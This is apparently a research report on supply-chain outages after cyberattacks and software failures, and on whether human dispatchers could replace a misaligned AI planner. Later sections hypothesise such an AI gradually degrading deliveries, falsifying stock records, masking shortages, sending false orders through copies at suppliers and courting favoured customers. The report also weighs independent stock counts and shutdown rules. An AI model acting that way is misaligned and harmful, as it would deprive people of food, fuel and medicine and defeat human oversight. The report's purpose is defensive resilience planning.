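If an airline has 3,000 broken crew assignments, and schedulers can repair 300 an hour while further cancellations break 250 an hour, catching up would take 3,000 ÷ 50 = 60 hours. If the airline flies only a third of its timetable, and new breakages fall in proportion to about 83 an hour, it would take about 14 hours. Southwest cut its schedule to about a third for several days, moved crews and aircraft into position, and was running almost normally by 30 December. People who have lost their planning system can do something similar with food or fuel by delivering fewer products to fewer places, as the British government did with its 298 priority filling stations in 2000.

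The Co-op also simplified its task. It announced that 12 of its most remote shops would get three times the usual volume of whatever goods were available, and another 20 would get double, because many of their customers had nowhere else to buy food. A few managers could draw up such a list without software, but they could not have calculated the right quantity of every product for 2,300 shops.

Some jobs are hard to do by hand when software fails. In early 2022, a cyberattack on Oiltanking, a German fuel storage company, stopped it from loading road tankers normally because its terminals relied on automated loading. Shell switched to other depots, and the shortage affected only about 230 filling stations, fewer than 2 per cent of the country's total. Customers still got fuel because other terminals were working, and hand loading played little part.

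Medicine leaves less room for error than food, so manual work is slow. OneBlood, a blood bank serving the south-eastern United States, labelled its blood by hand and asked hospitals to follow their plans for a critical shortage, while blood banks elsewhere sent supplies. *Cyberattack slows prescription processing at military pharmacies* (Cohen, 2024) reports that American military pharmacies also had to fill outpatient prescriptions manually after an attack on a company that processes prescription claims. Patients could still get medicine but had to wait. During an attack on Ahold Delhaize's American chains in November 2024, the pharmacy at one of them, Stop & Shop, at one point couldn't refill prescriptions at all, according to TechRadar's *Ahold Delhaize takes systems offline after cyberattack* (2026).

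### What separated quick recoveries from slow ones

Ten companies of different kinds are too few to show statistically what speeds up recovery. But several events hit two companies, or two parts of one company, at about the same time, so their recoveries can be compared more fairly.

The attack on Maersk also hit TNT Express, a delivery company owned by FedEx. Three weeks after the attack, FedEx said in its annual report that TNT was still handling much of its work manually and might never fully restore some systems. TNT needed until about September to restore its critical systems, and FedEx put the cost at around $400 million. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. The rebuild would have taken much longer without an undamaged copy of the directory its network uses to check which users and machines to trust. That copy was in an office in Ghana that had lost power at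 the time of the attack. Clean backups also help explain why the meat company JBS, which criminals attacked in 2021, was running nearly normally again within four days.

Hackers attacked Marks and Spencer and the Co-op within weeks of each other. Cybernews' *European supermarket giant limits operations amidst cyberattack* reports that the Co-op recovered more quickly because it promptly took its systems offline, which reportedly kept the attackers from locking them. The comparison slightly overstates the Co-op's advantage, because Marks and Spencer's longest outage was in online clothing, which the Co-op doesn't sell. Marks and Spencer's food shelves recovered much sooner than its website.

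A shutdown also disrupts operations. Ahold Delhaize stopped its warehouses as a precaution, while the American medicine distributor McKesson chose not to disconnect its systems when hackers stole data in August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Pharmaceutical giant McKesson warns of 'service degradation' following cyberattack*, reports that McKesson's customers saw at most intermittent problems. McKesson had received some assurance that the hackers were out. A company that suspected its own planning software would have no comparable assurance while the software was running.

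The December 2022 storm also hit other U.S. airlines, but most returned to normal days before Southwest. Their software handled the cancellations better, and many of them send crews through a few large hubs, where replacements are easier to find. Southwest's crews and aircraft move from city to city, so one cancellation disrupts more of the later flights.

When Blue Yonder's software failed, the British grocer Sainsbury's said it had contingency plans, and its service was back within days. Morrisons, another British grocer, switched to a slower backup system in its fresh food warehouses and later partly blamed the outage for a weak Christmas.

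Albert Heijn's shops in Belgium had a similar advantage over those in the Netherlands. The distribution centre in Tilburg usually supplies the Belgian shops, and when it stopped, they switched to an alternative supply system and brought in goods from other centres. A spokesperson told The Brussels Times that customers would barely have noticed. She had reason to play the problem down, but the newspaper also describes only limited shortages in Belgium.

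In these comparisons, a working alternative seems to have helped more than improvised manual work. Stock also delayed shortages, though mainly of goods that keep. Albert Heijn told customers to expect fewer gaps in frozen and long-life food than in fruit and vegetables. Stock helped Colonial's customers less, because motorists began panic buying before filling stations would have run out at normal demand. At the worst point, about two thirds of the stations in North Carolina had no petrol.

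It is harder to say how much it mattered that staff remembered the old way of working. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that companies drop manual procedures to save money and stop training staff to override systems, so those skills may be gone when a system fails. He gives no data, and none of the companies published a measure of its staff's experience. Nick Folland, the general counsel of Marks and Spencer, advised other firms at a parliamentary hearing in July 2025 to make sure they could operate with pen and paper for a time, which suggests his own company found this difficult.

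### Paying to get the software back

Criminals who lock a company's computers already use software for leverage, cutting off something the company depends on and offering to restore it for money. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the United States Senate that he decided to pay on the day of the attack. According to press reports, the unlocking tool the attackers sent was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. JBS paid $11 million to protect its customers and prevent further trouble, although most of its plants were already working again.

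These payments show that managers may give in within hours when food or fuel is at stake, far sooner than the Brazilian government gave in to the truckers of 2018. But the demands were small. A company that loses hundreds of millions in sales can easily justify paying $11 million, whereas no manager could grant lasting control over who gets fuel. Governments might also resist harder than companies, because yielding once invites further demands.

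### When the failure reached several firms

Most of these outages affected one company, or a few customers of one supplier, and shoppers went elsewhere. Albert Heijn has well over a third of Dutch supermarket sales, so if it had sold nothing, the other chains would have had to sell roughly 60 per cent more to make up for it. Because its shops stayed open and still had many goods, the others had to make up far less. Coop Sweden's customers could usually find another grocer, but some small places had none nearby.

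The widest recent failure began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and shops. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time. Most airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days because its crew-tracking software, much like Southwest's, could not catch up with the changes.

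CrowdStrike's failure reached thousands of organisations at once through a product they shared, and a common AI model could spread a fault in the same way (the surveys contain little information about which firms share suppliers). A shared failure also strains the people who make repairs. A supplier can send its best technicians to one failed firm, but not to thousands that fail on the same morning. However, CrowdStrike helped every customer to recover, and the fault did not return to computers that had been fixed.

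According to RedState's *Cleanup in Aisle IT* (2026), a single attack in October 2026 reached the refrigeration controls of at least 350 French supermarkets belonging to competing chains such as Carrefour, Monoprix and Intermarché, and staff in Paris threw away spoiled meat and frozen food. French authorities expected local disruption but no large shortages, according to Townhall's *Food Lion and Other Grocery Chains Lose Website, Apps After Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). Both are partisan American outlets, so some caution about the details is warranted. In early November a separate attack of the same kind hit several European supermarkets, including Ahold Delhaize's Belgian chain, as Gore-Langton reports.

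The attackers destroyed food but left the ordering and delivery systems alone, so the shops could restock. The affected shops belonged to rival chains and had only the makers of their cooling equipment in common. Grocers whose ordering agents run on the same language model have a similar hidden connection.

### Why a hostile planner would be harder to replace

Everyone could see these failures. When a screen goes blank or a loading dock is empty, staff know at once to start phoning. If an AI degraded deliveries gradually, the count of days in the table would start only when somebody noticed.

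Staff also had mostly accurate information. Southwest lost track of where many of its crews were, but pilots who got through to a scheduler told the truth, and the aircraft were where the airline thought they were. Albert Heijn's warehouse staff knew what was on their shelves, though not what the shops needed. If a misaligned AI falsified the stock records, staff would have to count the goods before they could plan anything, and in a warehouse that scatters its stock, that could take longer than the whole rebuild at Maersk.

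The attackers also interfered little once the companies had cut them off, but an AI with copies in the systems of suppliers, hauliers and customers could keep sending false orders while people tried to work around it.

The list of cases is also biased towards companies that survived, because large companies report their losses to investors and have the money to rebuild. KNP Logistics, a British haulage group with about 500 lorries, went into administration three months after an attack in 2023, and about 700 people lost their jobs. The company blamed the attack for its failure, though it already had financial difficulties. Many small hauliers would have fewer resources than KNP had to recover from an attack.

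Most importantly, every company in the table recovered by getting its old software back, so staff had to work by hand only until technicians restored it, usually for a few days or weeks. Restoring a misaligned AI from a backup would bring back the same misaligned AI. The company would instead need a planner it could trust, perhaps an older program or a different supplier's model, and would have to connect it to its records and test it. Companies normally take months or years to replace a warehouse management system, and they keep the old one running in the meantime. Of the companies in the table, only TNT may have had to run most of its business by hand for that long, and it kept its parcels moving but lost customers.

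## Whether human dispatchers could take over

In almost every outage, staff had to work by hand only until technicians restored the old software. If the software were misaligned, people might have to do its work for months. To take over, they would have to notice the fault and have the authority to switch the system off. They would then need trustworthy records, enough trained people, a way to reach drivers and a rule for whom to serve first. Strength in one of these doesn't make up for weakness in another, so even a large trained staff would achieve little if nobody had noticed the fault.

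### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the best-known account of why people struggle to take over from machines. It mostly discusses industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

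Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, waits to see the result and corrects too far the other way. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may be inexperienced again. Similarly, a planner who hasn't placed an order for five years could forget the cartons already on the road and order too many. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

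Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A dispatcher who took over suddenly would not know which drivers were free, which docks were closed or which shops had complained the day before.

She also warned that the first people to supervise automated systems were former manual operators, whose skills later generations would lack. The outages of the past decade may therefore make a human takeover look easier than it would be, since many of the staff who improvised had probably learned the work when software did less of it.

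Bainbridge's paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test its claims on planners. It ends with the point that people are impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and much less effective when they are. This favours logistics, because a grocer with four days of stock has time to think and ask for help, while a pilot may have seconds to react. But more time doesn't restore knowledge that nobody has kept up.

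### Noticing the fault and switching off

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making staff write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Human-on-the-loop oversight depends on this kind of sustained attention.

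Checking the system's reasoning is no easier. Companies install planning software because it weighs more information than a person can, so a person can't verify each decision in time. A planner can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

An automatic system can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a supplier starts delivering 5 per cent less flour, and the software fills the gap by moving flour from other warehouses. Shops notice nothing until all the warehouses run low together. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Planning software can break this rule without any intent to deceive, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to break it deliberately.

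Better software can make people less attentive. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard describes *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by its researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Assessing applications differs from approving orders, but both involve accepting or rejecting a long series of suggestions.

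People who notice something wrong still have to decide whether to switch the system off. Shutting it down is worth the cost if

chance that the system is misaligned × harm it would do > cost of shutting it down

If a shutdown would cost a grocer €200 million and an undetected misaligned planner would cost €2 billion, the grocer should shut the planner down once the chance that it is misaligned exceeds 10 per cent. Few managers would spend €200 million on a suspicion that had only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Customers might also bear much of the €2 billion, which would make the company even more reluctant.

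Skilled staff may be quicker to switch off automation. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Operators who know they can run a plant themselves lose little by doing this, but a dispatcher who has never worked without the software has good reason to leave it on.

Switching off the planner may also leave dispatchers without permission to move goods. Alzuhair points out that a company can't release, insure or legally sell food that its databases don't recognise. Staff would need the authority to release goods using paper documents, and insurers and inspectors would have to accept those documents.

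### What happens when people overrule the software

Studies of planners who overrule stock and forecasting software in ordinary times show where human judgement helps. In these studies, however, the software did most of the planning and was not designed to mislead planners.

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar and colleagues examined 19,417 combinations of product and shop in five stores of a supermarket chain. A system suggested each order, and the managers consistently moved some orders from busy days to quiet ones. How much they did this varied by product, depending on factors such as case size and shelf space. The researchers concluded that the managers improved on the system because they considered the cost of handling goods in the shop and the extra sales from fuller shelves, which the system ignored. But a rule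 the researchers derived from the managers' behaviour did better still, spreading the work more evenly with about the same stock.

Forecasters have a more mixed record. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners also did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

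An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and their planners changed between 61 and 92 per cent of monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose planners changed 8 per cent of weekly forecasts in one product group and 14 per cent in another. About a third of all changes went in the wrong direction. The table gives the median error of the software's forecast, of the final forecast, and of a forecast that repeats the last period's sales.

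| Forecasts | Software | After planners' review | Repeating last period's sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, planners raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| Manufacturers, planners lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 25.2% |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.2% |
| Retailer, planners raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Retailer, planners lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 13.5% | 13.5% | 12.7% |

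As the last column shows, the retailer would have forecast at least as well by repeating last week's sales as with its software or its planners. A shop that lost its forecasting software could therefore do this by hand with little loss of accuracy, at least compared with the software of 2004 and 2005. It would have to repeat the last normal week, because panic buying would make the orders too large and empty shelves would make them too small. For the manufacturers, repeating last month's sales was clearly worse.

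In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, profitability fell by 5.77 per cent when the company's merchants could override its software (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). Overrides raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining ones.

A likely explanation is that software learns from past sales, so people help most when the past is a poor guide or they know something missing from the data. Such situations would be common after a takeover, when customers were hoarding and many suppliers were late. But the retailer's planners changed at most 14 per cent of forecasts, and without software they would have to make all of them. A person who improves a few orders may do badly on the thousands that nobody used to check.

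### Skill loss under AI assistance

Direct evidence on logistics workers is scarce. *AI and Worker Learning* (2024), a randomised experiment on the grocery delivery platform Instacart, describes the long-term effects of AI on workers' learning as underexplored. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that AI guidance improved productivity and service in an experiment with nearly 6,000 Instacart shoppers, and that a shopper's experience affected how much it helped. Shoppers made these gains while they had the guidance, but a takeover depends on how well people perform after losing it.

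Hospital staff who plan radiotherapy have a job somewhat like a dispatcher's. They used to make complex plans by hand and now check plans made by software. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) collects their accounts of one planning tool, RadPlan. It saved time, but staff felt less sharp at manual planning and at checking quality, and some deferred to the tool against their own experience. One said that if it stopped working for a week, "the ground will give way" before they remembered how to manage alone. These are impressions, and staff may overestimate or underestimate their own decline.

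The most discussed measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which experienced doctors working without AI detected growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics adopted the technology and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients differed between the two periods, that the study included only 19 doctors, and that the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly. The study's co-author Yuichi Mori told Scientific American that more studies were needed and that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

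Controlled experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence, but they cover short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic and reading problems and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget arithmetic, so the effect probably comes partly from lost patience. A dispatcher who has to make forty phone calls also needs patience.

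In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help ended. Their results with AI also led to overestimates of how well they would do without it. A company that judged its fallback plan by how well its dispatchers worked with the software would make the same error. People chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between those who asked and those who didn't, although the researchers tried to account for earlier ability.

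People seem to learn a new skill less well with AI than without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, and later scored about 50 per cent on a test of understanding, against 67 per cent for the others. Some who asked the AI questions instead of handing it the whole task learned about as well as people without it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so the result goes against their employer's commercial interest.

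How people use an AI tool may matter more than whether they have it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that encouraged people to think about when to hand work to the AI kept their later unaided results close to, but not above, those of a group without AI. A dispatching program could similarly ask the dispatcher to choose a driver before showing its own choice.

A company that has let its dispatchers go won't get them back by switching off the AI. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the shortage of skilled staff and unwritten knowledge that remains after an organisation removes an AI system. The paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how long the shortage lasts.

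### How many loads people could dispatch by phone

Suppose a haulage network carries 20,000 loads a day, and after years of automation it has 150 trained dispatchers left. If each can arrange 40 loads a day by phone, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift, then

150 × 40 = 6,000 loads a day, or 30 per cent of normal

The numbers are invented, but they can be roughly checked against a real carrier. In *Goldilocks and the Three Dispatchers*, Procter and de Sousa Junior (2021) studied a mid-sized American trucking company that carried nearly 60,000 long-distance loads between May and October 2019. It had 1,110 drivers, 59 dispatchers and 10 planners. The planners chose a driver for each load, and the dispatchers passed the orders on to the drivers and dealt with problems.

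That is about 33 loads per planner per calendar day, or 46 if the planners worked only on weekdays, so 40 is a reasonable figure for choosing drivers with the help of software. But the dispatchers handled only about five or six loads each per day, because a long trip can take days and they had to look after the driver throughout. Procter and de Sousa Junior put the typical workload at 30 to 60 drivers per dispatcher. If everyone left in the network worked at these dispatchers' rate, 150 people would manage about 830 loads a day, or 4 per cent of normal. Deliveries from a local warehouse take hours instead of days, so the number of food and fuel loads each person could handle would probably fall between the dispatchers' figure and the planners'.

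The 150 dispatchers also need days off. If they worked five days a week, about 107 would be on duty each day, and the total would fall from 6,000 loads to about 4,300.

The number of human dispatchers who would be left to take over is uncertain. The freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) credits its recent results to AI, efficient working methods and discipline. Its annual reports show that its staff fell from about 17,400 at the end of 2022 to about 13,800 at the end of 2024. The freight market was weak in those years, so AI explains only part of the fall, but such companies need fewer of the people who arrange loads by phone.

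Food, fuel and medicine would only just fit into 30 per cent of road freight. In Eurostat's figures, which measure freight by weight times distance, food, drink and tobacco make up roughly a sixth of the total, farm products about a tenth and refined fuels a few per cent. These add up to about 30 per cent before counting medicine. Their share of loads may differ, because farm products often travel short distances. Dispatchers could leave out beer, sweets and tobacco, but they would have to add animal feed, packaging, water treatment chemicals and spare parts for power stations. Medicines add few loads, since one lorry can carry thousands of packs, but a mistake with them does more harm.

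At 21 per cent of normal, people would have to leave out some food, and at 4 per cent they could do little beyond fuel, medicine and a few staple foods. Two changes could raise the total quickly:

| Change | Loads a day | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 150 dispatchers, 40 loads each | 6,000 | 30% |
| Add 300 office staff with brief training, 20 loads each | 12,000 | 60% |
| 150 dispatchers, but drivers repeat the same run for five days | 15,000 | 75% |

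The last row assumes that a dispatcher makes one call to set up each five-day run, and that one run in five needs another call on any given day. Each load then takes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 calls instead of one, so 6,000 calls cover 15,000 loads. Repeating the same run each day leaves some lorries half empty, and it suits bread and diesel better than rarer medicines. There would also be too few vehicles if the routes were much less efficient than before.

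Companies short of trained people might assign them to the supply chain stages nearest the customer. When Trumpler and colleagues simulated the Beer Game with AI agents, giving the agents more autonomy improved results at stages nearer the factory and worsened them at stages nearer the customer, though the overall link between autonomy and cost was weak. In a partial takeover, people could run deliveries to shops and pharmacies first and leave factory orders to a simple formula.

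Reaching drivers by phone is the easiest part. They have mobile phones, and half the drivers at the American company kept the same dispatcher for the whole six months, so many would recognise the voice. But the phone numbers may exist only in the transport management system, so a company would need a printed list. If the planner was still running, it could keep sending instructions to the drivers' screens, so drivers would need to know in advance that a call from their own dispatcher takes priority.

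Dispatchers also need to know whom to serve first, and they don't have time to work that out between calls. If 150 people each used their own judgement, the hospitals with the most persistent staff would probably get the most deliveries. A short list that the government or the companies agree on beforehand, like Britain's list of 298 priority filling stations in 2000, would save time and prevent arguments. It would also make it harder for an AI to win supporters by favouring some customers over others.

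### Robotic warehouses

A driver with a phone and an address can deliver a load, but someone in a warehouse has to fill the lorry first. In an ordinary warehouse, people can walk the aisles, read labels and collect goods. If the stock is scattered, they will be slow, so it makes sense to send out full pallets of a few products instead.

The densest robotic warehouses have no aisles. In one common design, plastic bins stand in tall stacks packed side by side, and robots on top lift them out. To reach the bottom bin of a stack of 16, a robot has to remove the 15 above it. A person can't safely do this by hand, and without the database nobody knows which of tens of thousands of bins holds a given product, such as insulin. If each worker could somehow lift out and open a bin every two minutes, 20 people working eight hours a day would need about ten days to search 50,000 bins.

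Much depends on whether the software that moves the robots is separate from the AI that plans. If it is, staff could disconnect the planner and request bins one at a time by number. The robots would still do the lifting, but staff would need a trustworthy list of what each bin contained. If the two systems can't run separately, staff couldn't get to the goods until a supplier installed a replacement.

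A country could also bypass such a warehouse by sending full lorryloads of one product straight from factories to shops. That works well for flour or bottled water, but badly for a pharmacy that needs three packs each of a thousand medicines. Medicines may therefore depend on warehouse access more than food does, even though they need fewer lorries.

### False records

In an ordinary outage, staff can start from the last good record. If the system stopped on Sunday, Sunday's stock list is a reasonable guide on Monday, though it grows less accurate with each delivery. But if a misaligned planner has been reporting false stock levels, staff don't know when the false entries began, so older copies of the records may be wrong too.

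A planner could create a shortage by recording either more or less stock than there is. Overstating it leads to empty shelves, as theft or damage would. If the planner understates it, goods sit unused while shops are told there are none. Theft and damage don't produce unrecorded stock, so finding a lot of it would be a stronger warning sign.

People can find such errors by counting goods themselves and comparing the count with records that the planner can't change:

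expected stock = last independent count + goods that suppliers delivered − goods that customers received

Suppose staff counted 1,000 cartons on Monday. By Friday, suppliers' invoices show 600 more and the shops' own receipts show 500 delivered to them, so there should be 1,100. If the planner reports 700, someone should look for the other 400.

A full count of an ordinary warehouse is slow but feasible. Twenty people who each check one pallet position a minute would get through 20,000 positions in about 17 hours. A random sample would be enough to raise suspicion. If records are normally wrong for 10 per cent of positions and false entries raise this to 15 per cent, checking about 250 positions has roughly an 80 per cent chance of revealing the change, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

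Random checks would miss a planner that gave false stock figures for only a handful of vital products, so staff should count those products every time. Warehouse software often tells staff which shelves to count, and at many companies that use AI agents, the agents already correct stock data without approval. For the counts to be independent, a person has to choose the shelves, and staff have to record the results somewhere the agents can't edit. Independent counts also help against accidental faults, and would probably recover part of their cost by finding ordinary errors.

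### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets extra duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For critical infrastructure, these are only "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Food, petrol and medicine aren't on the list. A safety component directly protects equipment or people, as a water-pressure monitor does, so even an electricity company's ordering software probably wouldn't count. "Road traffic" appears to mean traffic control rather than the dispatching of lorries.

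Dispatching software could still count as high-risk under a separate class, which covers AI that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. A system that gives the best loads to drivers with the best records might qualify. The class is meant to protect workers, so it would do little for the customers receiving the deliveries.

For high-risk systems, the developer must make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay alert to automation bias. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have not yet taken effect. They cover noticing a fault and switching the system off, but don't require anyone to be able to do the work afterwards.

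NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, comes closer to covering logistics. It covers food wholesalers and large food producers, oil pipelines, refineries and storage, hospitals and drug manufacturers. Its road transport category includes traffic authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems, but not ordinary hauliers. The directive generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover, which would exclude most European hauliers anyway.

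Companies covered by the NIS2 directive must plan for business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, but the directive doesn't mention manual operation. A grocer could meet much of this requirement with excellent backups, and restoring from them would also bring back a misaligned planner.

The EU's 2022 Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers companies that governments designate as critical, which can include food wholesalers and logistics firms. These companies must plan how to recover from incidents, including by considering alternative supply chains. They must also consider staff training and exercises, but the directive does not require them to rehearse. By contrast, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year. National laws may add to these duties, but no EU rule requires a grocer, fuel distributor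 or drug wholesaler to practise running deliveries without its software.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that seemed laughable. A grocer could give its planners similar practice by having them order one product in fifty without software. If these manual orders reduced profit as much as the overrides did at the car-parts retailer, the practice would cost about 0.1 per cent of profits (5.77 per cent of a fiftieth). Ordering without software might cost several times as much as overriding it, but the total would still be small. A competitor that skipped the practice would save even that, so companies may not do much of it unless a regulator asks all of them to.
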